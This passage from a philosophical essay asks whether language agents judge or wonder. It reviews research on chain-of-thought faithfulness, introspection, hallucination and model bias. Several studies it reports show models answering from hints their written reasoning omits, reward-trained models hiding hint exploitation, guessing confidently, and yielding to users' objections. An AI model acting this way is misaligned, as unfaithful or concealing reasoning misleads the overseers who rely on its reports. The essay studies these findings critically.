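None of these experiments compares what happens in a model when it accepts a proposition, supposes it, reads it in a quotation and denies it. Researchers could make this comparison with the clock. Every version of the context would contain two times and the words "the clock is an hour off", followed by the same neutral text. They would record the model's activity as it read that neutral text. In one version, the times would differ by an hour, giving the model good reason to accept the claim. In the other three, the times would match, and the context would tell the model to suppose that the clock was off, quote an employee who thought so, or deny that it was.

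A probe could easily succeed by detecting the word "suppose", so it would have to work in versions without the word, such as one where a training exercise was announced several paragraphs earlier. Some of the suppositions would also have to be true, because people often suppose what they already believe, and a probe tested only on false suppositions might just be distinguishing true claims from false ones. After training on clocks, the probe would also have to work for disks, trains and painkillers to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

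The researchers would then have to move the activity in the training exercise towards the pattern for acceptance. A model that had been saying what it would do if the clock were off should now ask to correct the clock, and should keep treating it as wrong after the exercise ended. If the model only mentioned clocks more often, the pattern would represent the topic rather than the attitude. The pattern should also disappear if the researchers changed one of the two times to match the other and gave the model no other reason to think the clock was off.

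A similar experiment could look for wondering. Researchers would compare an agent that has just raised the question of why a report is late with one that has read the same question in an old email that someone else has already dealt with. They would also need an agent that was equally unsure of the cause but had neither raised nor read the question. Any state that appeared only in the first agent would be a candidate for wondering, especially if it returned after an interruption and disappeared when the agent learned the answer.

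The researchers could then strengthen that state and see whether the agent tested more possible causes, as Drucker would expect, or kept returning to the late report, as Deigan would expect. They would also need to compare it with an agent that had an unfinished job but no question, such as copying a list of names into a file. If the same state appeared in the second agent and disappeared when the copying was done, it would only be a sign that the agent had something left to do.

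## Evidence from written reasoning and self-reports

Many people who use a language agent can read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but few can record its internal activity. If a line in that reasoning, such as "The clock is an hour off", is a judgement or reliably expresses one, they can learn what the agent judges by reading it. Otherwise, they may learn very little about what the agent thinks, however sensible the reasoning sounds.

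### The voice in the head

Philosophers have the same disagreement about inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that people often notice when adding up a bill or rehearsing a phone call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) sorts the main views by whether an inner sentence expresses a thought, helps someone think, or is itself a thought. A philosopher can hold more than one of these views.

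Carruthers thinks that an inner sentence at most expresses a judgement, which the thinker discovers by interpreting the sentence. He argues in *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017) that this makes judgements unconscious on two accounts of consciousness. On the first, an event is conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other systems, which is true of inner speech but not of the judgement behind it. On the second, an event is conscious when someone is aware of it without having to interpret anything, and the thinker has to interpret inner speech to become aware of the judgement.

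If agents resemble people in this respect, the line about the clock could be evidence of a judgement, but it isn't itself one. We trust a person's inner speech as evidence because we assume she has judgements for it to express. We can't assume this about the agent, because we are trying to find out whether it has judgements.

Keith Frankish gives inner speech a bigger role in thinking. In an example the encyclopedia adapts from him, someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues asks herself, "What will it be like?" The question prompts her to remember earlier parties, and she predicts that Henry, an annoying colleague, will be there. "I can't face that; I won't go," she concludes. Frankish counts these sentences as parts of her thinking because she couldn't have reached the decision in this way without them. He also thinks an inner sentence can be a commitment to act and reason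 in line with its content. In the agent's record, a question similarly leads to a search, and a sentence ends it.

Wade Munroe thinks an inner sentence can function as a judgement if a feeling of rightness accompanies it. The feeling lets the sentence end an inquiry and lead to action. Without it, the same words would presumably be only a suggestion. A language agent's sentence might also function as a judgement if some internal signal had the same effect as this feeling. Readers of the agent's reasoning couldn't see the signal, because the words would be the same with or without it.

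Munroe also argues that some reasoning depends on inner speech. A person doing a long sum in her head may keep repeating "six" until she needs to carry it. The word is essential to the sum, but on the theory of memory that Munroe uses, the person stores only its sound and has to interpret it as the number six again before she can go on. Written reasoning may work similarly, since a number the model wrote earlier can affect its answer only when the network processes the token for that number. On this view, the thinking would consist of writing and processing the words together, rather than the text alone.

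### Inner speech for a larger system

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner suggests that language models could supply the inner speech of a larger system. He thinks a model by itself is a poor candidate for a thinker, because it blends the writing of millions of people with different views and has no lasting memories or goals. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but if the user deletes the insult from the context, it will carry on as though nothing had happened.

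He takes the idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that young children talk themselves through difficult tasks and thought that this talk gradually becomes silent. Many children learn to tie their shoes with a rhyme about rabbit ears, which reminds them what to do next and where to look. Jean Piaget had dismissed this talk as a developmental dead end. Experiments on adults give Vygotsky some support. When people have to keep repeating distracting sentences, they get worse at orienting themselves in tasks that require combining the shape of a space with other cues.

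Buckner describes early systems that used a model in this way. In 2022, Google researchers built a robot whose camera and other modules added plain English sentences to a shared text, which a language model used for planning. When the robot failed to lift a block that was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one. In a 2023 system called Tree of Thoughts, a model wrote several possible next steps towards a solution, and a separate stage evaluated them. In one test, the system solved 74 per cent of puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, while GPT-4 on its own solved 7.3 per cent.

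Tree of Thoughts is an old system, but it is still a useful example because it writes possible steps and evaluates them in separate stages. When the model first writes a step, the system hasn't yet accepted it and is at most entertaining it. If the system judges anything, it does so when it evaluates the step and relies on it. An ordinary agent writes one continuous text with no separate evaluation stage, so we can't tell from the layout which sentences it has accepted.

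Buckner's proposal fits language agents better than chatbots, because agents have files and tools for the model to work with. But it leaves open whether the agent's sentences are judgements. If the model's text is the agent's inner speech, Carruthers and Frankish can disagree about it just as they disagree about human inner speech.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

If the sentences in an agent's reasoning are part of its thinking, we would expect them to be related to how it reaches its answer. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model that uses a hint also mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by suggesting it or by arranging the right answers to earlier examples in a fixed pattern. The models often gave the favoured answer and explained it without mentioning the suggestion or pattern.

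Those models weren't trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two that were, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test on twelve models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as having influenced a model if the model switched to the suggested answer. A separate model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The reasoning did so in 70 per cent of 10,276 cases, with rates for individual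 models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. The models acknowledged relying on their own supposed earlier answer in only 36 per cent of cases.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more obvious hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging them, or updates to the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model that wasn't trained to reason. Scoring also affects the results: another method of scoring the same responses raised Young's overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. Every study found many cases in which the reasoning omitted something that had changed the answer, but the figures shouldn't be read as measuring a fixed degree of honesty in a model.

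Young also searched for words associated with the hints and found them in about 88 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 29 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt asked them to choose one option, so they didn't repeat all their reasoning in the answer, just as people usually don't when they work through a question separately.

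People make similar omissions. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the right, but they gave its quality as their reason and didn't mention its position. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred it, but it would be strange to conclude that they hadn't judged it to be the best.

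When a model follows the professor's hint but writes a page of chemistry that doesn't mention it, the page isn't a full account of how the model reached its answer. The model may still have judged that the answer was right. But if it would have given the same answer whatever chemistry it had written, it didn't infer the answer from the chemistry, at least on Boghossian's account. Such omissions therefore give us more reason to doubt that an agent inferred its answer from its written reasoning than to doubt that it judged the answer to be right.

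### Changing a step

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves something out. They can also alter a step to test whether the reasoning affects what the model does next. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or inserting a confident claim that a wrong answer was right. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there.

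If a model relies on a step in its written reasoning, altering that step should lead it to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, this happened in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22 per cent on questions about academic subjects and 41 per cent on a set of harder reasoning problems. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's written reasoning matters more when the task is difficult for the model.

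The researchers had altered the mathematics problems differently from the others, so they also tried similar changes on easy and hard tasks. Changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases on difficult arithmetic, about sixteen times the rate on the school problems. A second small model showed the same general pattern. A third, trained specifically to reason, made fewer of these errors, and difficulty affected its error rate less.

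On the easy problems, the model evidently didn't depend on the sentence that Jia and Mu altered. It may have worked out the answer inside a forward pass, as the Claude models did when they identified a spider without writing the word. It could also have recovered the right number from the question and the earlier steps, which were still in the context. The test therefore doesn't show that the model could have done without all of its written reasoning.

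When a model follows an altered step on a hard problem, it is using the step at least partly as a premise. This supports the view that some of the reasoning happens through the text. It is less clear whether the model accepts the step as true. A student lost in a proof may carry on from a misprinted line because she has nothing else to go on, without any view about whether it is true.

Sometimes the model instead corrects the alteration, writing something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". It then seems to reject a sentence in its own reasoning, which suggests that a sentence can appear there without being the model's judgement. It is hard to say how often this happens. Jia and Mu used another model to distinguish explicit corrections from cases in which the model ignored the error, but rewording the judge's instructions changed the proportion of errors classed as ignored from 4 to 89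 per cent. Two human readers thought the judge had counted too many corrections.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, avoided inserting errors. They cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If *p*(*i*) is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after *i* sentences, the effect of sentence *i* on that confidence is

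Δ(*i*) = *p*(*i*) − *p*(*i* − 1)

They call the sentence with the largest Δ the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, one of the three models they tested, confidence usually rose sharply at a single sentence, with a median increase 4.6 times as large as the next largest. On average the boundary came near the middle of the reasoning, but Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, the models hardly changed their answers, although they often went on to express doubts and check their work.

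Before the boundary, models sometimes favoured a different answer with some confidence and later dropped it. When gpt-oss-20b tried the same mathematics problem more than once, most of these temporary answers came up again. Reasoning that included them was more than twice as long as reasoning that went straight to the final answer. Here the text seems to accompany a real search among possible answers, though some of the search might happen inside the network.

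The boundary may not be the moment of judgement, although it occurs at a particular time and the question seems settled afterwards. The researchers measured what the model would say if it had to answer at once, and people who have to answer at once often guess. In some problems, the sudden rise may also have a less interesting cause, such as the model writing down the last number it needs. The evidence of a judgement would be better if the model also stopped considering other answers without being told to, but Scalena and colleagues' models often went on writing as if they were still considering them.

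Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. They tested this with gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics by changing some of the numbers in the text by up to 5. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer 95 per cent of the time. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and left out the text after it, the model kept its answer only 61 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in the first condition the model still had a correct copy of the working that led to its answer. The result for the earlier text is still good evidence that the model was using what it had written. The study included only problems on which reasoning improved the answer, so its results don't apply to easy questions that a model can answer without reasoning.

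A check can be real even if it changes nothing. If the woman on the train had gone home to try her front door, she would have found it locked, but she would still have been checking. To tell whether a model is really checking, we would need to know whether it would have changed its answer if there had been a mistake. The corrections in Jia and Mu's experiment suggest that models sometimes would. Expressions of doubt are weaker evidence of an open question when they come after the boundary, where nothing the model goes on to write affects its answer. A model that writes "I wonder whether that's right" there may only be following the usual form of careful reasoning.

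### Dots in place of words

Text can also help a model for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small models on two hard problems, including finding numbers in a list that add up to zero. The models could solve the problems if they first produced a row of dots, but not if they had to answer immediately. The dots carry no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another place to calculate before answering. The models needed special training to use the dots, so this doesn't show that ordinary written reasoning works the same way. If it did, Scalena and colleagues' changes to the early numbers would have done little harm.

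Researchers have also trained models to reason without producing any text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues fed the network's final list of numbers back in as the next input instead of using it to pick a token. This model did better than one using written reasoning on some logic problems that require a search, apparently because one list of numbers could represent several possible next steps rather than the single step given in a written sentence.

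Similarly, the psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey found that people sometimes describe having a definite thought without being aware of any words or images that convey it. If those descriptions are accurate, not every human judgement is an inner sentence.

A model that reasons without words produces no sentences that could be its judgements, so if it judges anything, it does so in its internal activity. This makes it harder to hold that all thinking in these systems must be in the text. Ordinary models may still use the sentences they write in their thinking, just as people who need paper to do sums use what they write, even though others can do the sums in their heads. A model's line about the clock could be part of its thinking in one task and only a report in another. A model that reasons without words also raises the possibility that an agent keeps several answers open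 without writing a question, though on Drucker's account it would also have to test them to count as wondering.

### Asking the model

Asking a model what it is thinking might seem simpler. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Mann and Gregory asked a closely related model whether it had inner speech (*Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*). It said that it did. When they asked for the last thing it had said to itself, it answered, "What is the best way to solve this problem?"

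Mann and Gregory also gave the model tasks that people would usually do by talking to themselves. When they asked who was the first man on the moon and requested only the last word of the answer, the model answered "Armstrong". But when they asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", it answered "bells", where a person would run through the line silently and say "sleigh". It also answered that "shorten" doesn't rhyme with the invented word "lorten", because the vowel in one is "o" while the vowel in the other is "o". They found "at best mixed evidence" of inner speech.

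They add that everything the model did makes sense if it is a very advanced autocomplete, so we should be reluctant to credit it with any mental states. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because a system that completes text may do so by thinking. Their experiment is too old to tell us much about current models, but it shows that this model's self-reports were unreliable. Its answers described rehearsing words before saying them, but it then failed at a task that such rehearsal should have made easy.

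Mann and Gregory define inner speech as internal representations that have linguistic structure and that an agent both generates and can access. The written reasoning of today's agents fits this definition better than anything Mann and Gregory found. It has linguistic structure, the agent produces it, and the model can use it in later steps. Whether it is internal depends partly on where we draw the agent's boundaries. We can therefore replace their question about hidden speech with the harder question of whether an agent does any thinking by writing this visible text.

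### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Psychologists rely heavily on what people say about their own minds. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova cites the view that introspection gives us our only direct access to conscious states, and that every other measure of consciousness ultimately depends on it. If a friend says she has been wondering about something all morning, we normally believe her, even though people can be badly mistaken about their own reasons, as the shoppers were.

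A language model has learned from a vast number of people's reports of their own thoughts, so it could write "I've been wondering about that" in the right places whether or not it had been wondering. Philosophers call this the gaming problem. Later training makes it worse, because a company can teach a model to say that it has thoughts, or that it has none, without changing anything else about how the model works, and the report is then evidence of what the company chose.

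Children also learn to talk about their minds from other people, and we believe them. But a child learns the word "wonder" when, being human, she is probably wondering, so the word becomes connected to the state. A model learns which words come before and after "wonder". The model might develop a state like wondering because that helps it predict what curious people write, and the word might become connected to that state. We can't assume this has happened just because the model uses the word correctly.

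Zakharova argues that models don't introspect at all, even if some of their reports are accurate. She criticises the "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She thinks introspection also requires a subject who persists while it takes place, and that a model has none because each step of a conversation is processed separately, possibly on different machines. She points out that a fictional character's diary can be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist.

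This argument is less persuasive for an agent. The text and the internal activity it causes connect each step to the next, and it isn't obvious why the same machines have to process every step. Zakharova could reply that a connected series of steps isn't yet a subject. Whether it is one depends on who the thinker would be. A running instance lasts long enough to report briefly on what it has just judged.

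Zakharova's argument about evidence is better. Someone who feels a pain and reports it can't be right that someone is in pain but wrong about who it is. She thinks models' reports can be wrong in this way because they rely on information that anyone could use. In an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, a model estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. It could have based this estimate on how odd its text was, without any introspection, and it could have reached the same estimate from another model's text.

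An agent that writes "I was wondering about the time zone" may likewise be summarising its earlier reasoning. If the harness gave it another agent's reasoning labelled as its own, it would probably say the same. We can still use a report as evidence without knowing whether it counts as introspection. A petrol gauge doesn't introspect, but it shows how much fuel is left because the needle moves with the level. For an agent, we need to know whether its reports change with its internal state when the text stays the same.

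### Planting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests whether a model can notice a concept planted in its internal activity. Lindsey first found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread. He then told a model that he might plant a thought in its activity, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. The text didn't mention bread, so the model couldn't get the answer by rereading the conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it named the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the planted concept from its own words about bread.

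Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named a concept in about a fifth of trials when it was planted in the model's activations at the most suitable layer and strength. It almost never reported a planted thought when there was none. This low rate of false alarms matters more than the modest success rate, because a model that always claimed to notice a planted thought would be right whenever there was one, even if it couldn't detect them.

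In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Hahami and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also got a success rate of about a fifth. But the model did badly when they asked it to pick the concept from a list, or changed how they asked whether a concept was present. It was much better at judging how strongly they had planted the concept, choosing the correct level out of four up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The model may have enough access to its own activity to judge how strong a planted concept is, but not enough to identify it reliably.

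These experiments answer part of Zakharova's worry, because the reports depended on the model's own activity and not on text that anyone could read. She could still say that they show only self-monitoring, which many simple systems do. They also don't show that a model can notice its own judging or wondering. A concept such as bread isn't true or false, so a model that notices it hasn't noticed a judgement. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can distinguish between accepting that a clock is off and merely supposing that it is. To report wondering accurately, a model would have to distinguish between a question it is asking and one it has only read.

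### What an agent's "I wonder" is worth

A report is evidence of wondering only to the extent that an agent is more likely to make it when it is wondering than when it isn't. We can write this as a ratio:

*R* = P("I wonder" | wondering) / P("I wonder" | not wondering)

If *R* is 1, the words are not evidence that the agent was wondering. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent wrote "I wonder" in 60 per cent of the cases where it was wondering about a fault and in 50 per cent of those where it wasn't. *R* would then be 1.2, and the words should hardly change anyone's view of whether it was wondering. For a friend who seldom says such things unless she means them, *R* might be 20 or more.

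Nobody knows how much more likely a language agent is to write "I wonder" when it is wondering than when it is not, because nobody has an independent way of telling when it is wondering. There is good reason to think the ratio is low, though, since an agent can learn from human writing that the phrase belongs near the start of a diagnosis. The sentence "I wonder whether the server's time zone changed" is therefore very weak evidence by itself that the agent wondered about anything. It is somewhat better evidence that the agent represented the time zone as a possible cause, because it would otherwise be hard to explain why the agent mentioned the time zone rather than something irrelevant.

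Two easy tests could show whether the ratio should be higher. An investigator could put the answer in the context beforehand and see whether the agent still wrote "I wonder". If it did so just as often, the phrase would be a habit of style. She could also cut the agent's reasoning short after each sentence, as Scalena and colleagues did, to see whether it had already settled on an answer when it expressed doubt. In the invented record, the agent wrote the line before it had read the clock, which is some evidence that the line was not an afterthought.

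Next, she could replace the sentence with an instruction to check the time zone and run the agent again. If the agent otherwise behaved the same, the words "I wonder" added nothing to the suggestion that followed them. If the agent had compared several causes after its own question but now accepted the first plausible one, that would be evidence that the question affected its reasoning. The evidence would be stronger if changing the question led to a matching change in the answers the agent considered. Such a result would fit Frankish's view that the question is part of the thinking, but an unconscious questioning attitude of the kind Carruthers describes could also underlie the words.

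An agent's training would also affect the ratio. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned what they were doing less than 2 per cent of the time. Training that rewards only results can thus lead a model to leave out what it is doing, and training that rewards thoughtful-sounding text could lead an agent to add questions it isn't really asking. An "I wonder" would be stronger evidence if the agent's training had never rewarded it for sounding curious. The evidence would be stronger still if engineers had removed people's talk of wondering from the training text and the agent had come up with its own way of saying that a question was on its mind.

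The most useful experiment would combine Lindsey's method with the search for an open question inside the model. If researchers found a state that seemed to amount to wondering, they could strengthen it in some trials and weaken it in others, give the agent the same text each time, and ask whether it was wondering about the late report. To pass, the agent would have to say yes more often when the state was stronger, and say no when it had only read the question in somebody else's email. The researchers would also have to choose the state for how it guided the agent's search for an answer, because if they chose it for making the agent write "I wonder", the agent's reports would be bound to agree with it.

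## Evidence from how agents settle and raise questions

Someone who has judged that a clock is wrong will usually say so again if a colleague asks an hour later, and will take it back if the clock she compared it with turns out to be the faulty one. Someone who was only guessing may give a different answer each time. An investigator can look for this difference in a language agent by watching what it does on many occasions, without reading its internal activity or relying on what it writes about itself.

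### Guesses that read like judgements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

A person who had judged that the birthday was 3 July would not give a date in June when asked again. Each attempt was a separate run, so perhaps three instances each made a judgement and none contradicted itself. But none seems to have had any reason to prefer its date to the other 364, so by Sosa's standard of competence each date was at best a guess. The instruction makes matters worse, because any reply amounted to a claim to know.

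Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two parts. The first concerns a model's initial training, which fits it to a large body of text. They compare producing sentences with the easier job of sorting plausible sentences into valid ones and errors. A model can do the sorting if we count a sentence as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. For a model that writes without a prompt, they prove that

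err ≥ 2 × err(sort) − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err(sort) is how often it sorts sentences wrongly when half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid sentences and errors. δ measures how far the model's probabilities for sentences above the threshold depart from those of the training text, and the paper argues that δ is small after this kind of training.

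Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to erroneous answers, |V|/|E|, is tiny, and no pattern helps anyone tell the right date from the wrong ones if they haven't seen it before. A model that matches the text well must therefore write some false dates, even if the text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

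The theorem explains a model's false date without supposing that the model ever took it to be true. It doesn't rule out judgement either, because it covers any system that fits the statistics of a text, whatever happens inside the system. Kalai and colleagues consider it unimportant that models write one word at a time, since people speak that way too.

Tests also encourage models to guess. A student who gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank should answer every question, however little she knows. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a company that wants high scores will end up with a model that guesses. The 2025 paper *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

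So we can infer little about the quality of the agent's evidence from the confident tone of "The clock is an hour off". But a student who bluffs in an exam still makes judgements about other things, and may judge that she is bluffing. A model that habitually guesses states its judgements, if it has any, in the same way as its guesses, which makes them harder to find.

### What a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues suggest changing the tests, and their suggestion would also help with finding judgements. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a mistake would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the score it can expect from answering is

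*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty for a mistake is one point when *t* is 0.5 and nine points when *t* is 0.9. A sensible test-taker will offer guesses only when the penalty is small, but she will go on stating what she has judged to be true, at least until the penalty becomes extreme.

If an agent did the same, the answers it kept giving at high penalties would be better candidates for judgements than the ones it dropped. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave like this. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) report a discouraging result in *QuestBench*, which is mainly about how models ask for missing information. On planning problems, the models tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was an option.

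An agent could also pass the test without judging anything. A bookmaker's program can calculate a horse's chance of winning, compare it with a threshold and decline the bet, and we need not suppose that it has formed a view about the race. Declining to answer at the right times is evidence that an agent responds to the quality of its evidence, but accepting a proposition requires more than that.

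The same goes for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 research by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The 2025 paper on models' limits describes models as systematically overestimating their chances of being right. Both could be correct, because a model may assign sensible probabilities to a short list of options and still sound far too sure when it writes freely. Models from 2022 are also a poor guide to current ones.

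A model can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, meaning no miscalibration on their measure, although it knew nothing about the language. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is well calibrated without distinguishing one day from another. Calibration becomes interesting when confidence differs from case to case and the differences match what happens.

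Even an excellent forecaster who says there is a 70 per cent chance of rain may not judge that it will rain. Similarly, an agent might assign good probabilities to every possible cause of a late report without judging whether any of them was the actual cause.

Penalising mistakes could show whether an agent's stated confidence guides what it does. Suppose an agent says it is 60 per cent confident that a clock is wrong, then takes a test in which a mistake loses nine points. If it answers that the clock is wrong, either the stated number did not reflect its confidence or the agent ignored it. If it declines to answer, that would suggest the confidence it stated guided its choice. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had given the number in a different session, since an agent can follow a rule about "60 per cent" just by reading the figure in its context, whoever wrote it there.

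### Good arguments and mere insistence

When an agent revises a claim, the revision is evidence of judgment only if it has the right cause. *The System Hallucination Scale* mentions evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Training on their ratings may therefore teach a model to give way whenever a user objects, which looks the same as being convinced.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) let agents run without a task. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, had been writing about its own nature and brought in Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems. When the human operator challenged the connection, the agent gave it up and wrote that it tended towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections". This self-criticism was perceptive, and it may have guided the agent's work, which changed direction afterwards. But the agent might have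 admitted the same fault even if the connection had been sound. To find out, we would have to see whether it defended a good argument against an equally vague challenge.

According to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, models rated identical texts differently depending on who they were told had written them. The models were strongly biased against Chinese authors, and they generally trusted people more than they trusted other AI systems.

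It is sometimes reasonable to consider who wrote something. A patient should give more weight to a doctor's opinion about a rash than to a neighbour's, even if they use the same words. The opinion attributed to a Stanford professor in Young's experiments was also some evidence. But an author's nationality is no evidence of whether an argument the reader can see is a good one. People also make the mistake of treating irrelevant facts about an author as evidence. Juliet, the professor who underrates her black students, is still judging their essays, though unfairly. The Zurich result is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust a model's verdicts than to deny that they are verdicts.

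Bias also makes persuasion hard to recognise. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* examines whether agents that negotiate contracts or debate with one another are responding to each other's arguments or to a bias already in their models. If an agent's bias would have led it to favour a proposal anyway, it will seem to have been persuaded by whoever argued for it. Its opinion is more likely to depend on the arguments if good arguments move it against the proposal and bad ones don't, even when they are repeated often.

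An agent that behaved like this would meet the usual condition that acceptance responds to evidence. Its behaviour would also count against the claim that models only associate, because one good argument would have changed what the agent accepted when many repetitions could not. But there would still be a simpler explanation, that the agent might be producing the reply a reasonable person would give to each argument, without holding any opinion between replies.

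### Rating the news

Some researchers think that models only ever imitate in this way. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to rate 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. They gave each model the text of each site's home page but no definition of reliability, and asked for keywords to explain the rating. They compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a service whose human assessors apply fixed criteria such as accuracy and openness about ownership. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, are now old.

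The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32 per cent of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. The models wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others, even in samples of equal size. Politicians' names and phrases such as "deep state" often appeared among the keywords for sites the models rated unreliable.

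Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web addresses, without the home pages. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model picks out the wrong sites or misses the right ones. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. Loru and colleagues ask whether a model that can rate a site without reading it is assessing the content at all.

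One study had fifty volunteers and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure to judge whether websites were reliable. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them by importance, looked at a site's home page and up to two articles, and then decided. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups rated, the agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many that it considered reliable. The volunteers' ratings had no clear relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked openness about ownership highly, while the volunteers often ranked it last and cared more about tone and style.

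Loru and colleagues conclude that models rely on word associations and statistical patterns, where a person would reason about the context. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking.

### Imitating judgement or judging badly

The experiment with web addresses is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Someone who has heard about a newspaper for years can judge it unreliable when she sees its name, without opening a copy. A Scientific American article about research of this kind lists expectations about the source among the things readers bring in when they assess a headline, then claims that language models cannot carry out such steps. Yet a model that rates a site by its address seems to be using expectations about the source. The result does suggest that GPT made little use of the page when it had one.

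Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but Loru and colleagues suggest that the volunteers did so by thinking about what accuracy involves and the models by following patterns from their training. The rankings themselves don't support this distinction, so they rely on earlier psychology for the volunteers and on indirect signs, such as the keywords, for the models. They also accept that people often go by surface impressions. The volunteers agreed with NewsGuard less than the agents did, yet nobody would conclude that the volunteers weren't judging, so agreement with NewsGuard isn't a good test of real judgement.

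The political skew is better evidence of association. A politician's name on a home page is no reason to think a site unreliable, and a model that only associated the name with unreliable sites would make the mistakes that Loru and colleagues found. But a person who had seen many unreliable right-leaning sites and generalised too quickly would make the same mistakes by inference. We could distinguish these explanations by adding a good reason to trust the site, such as a record of correcting errors promptly, while leaving the politicians' names in place. If that record changed the model's rating, the rating did not depend on the names alone.

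The comparison with people is also odd, because each volunteer went through the whole procedure, while each agent did only part of it. One agent ranked the criteria, two collected the pages, five others each assessed a single criterion, and another gave the verdict. So the agent that put accuracy first did not decide whether a site was reliable. Reversing the ranking would show whether it influenced the verdict.

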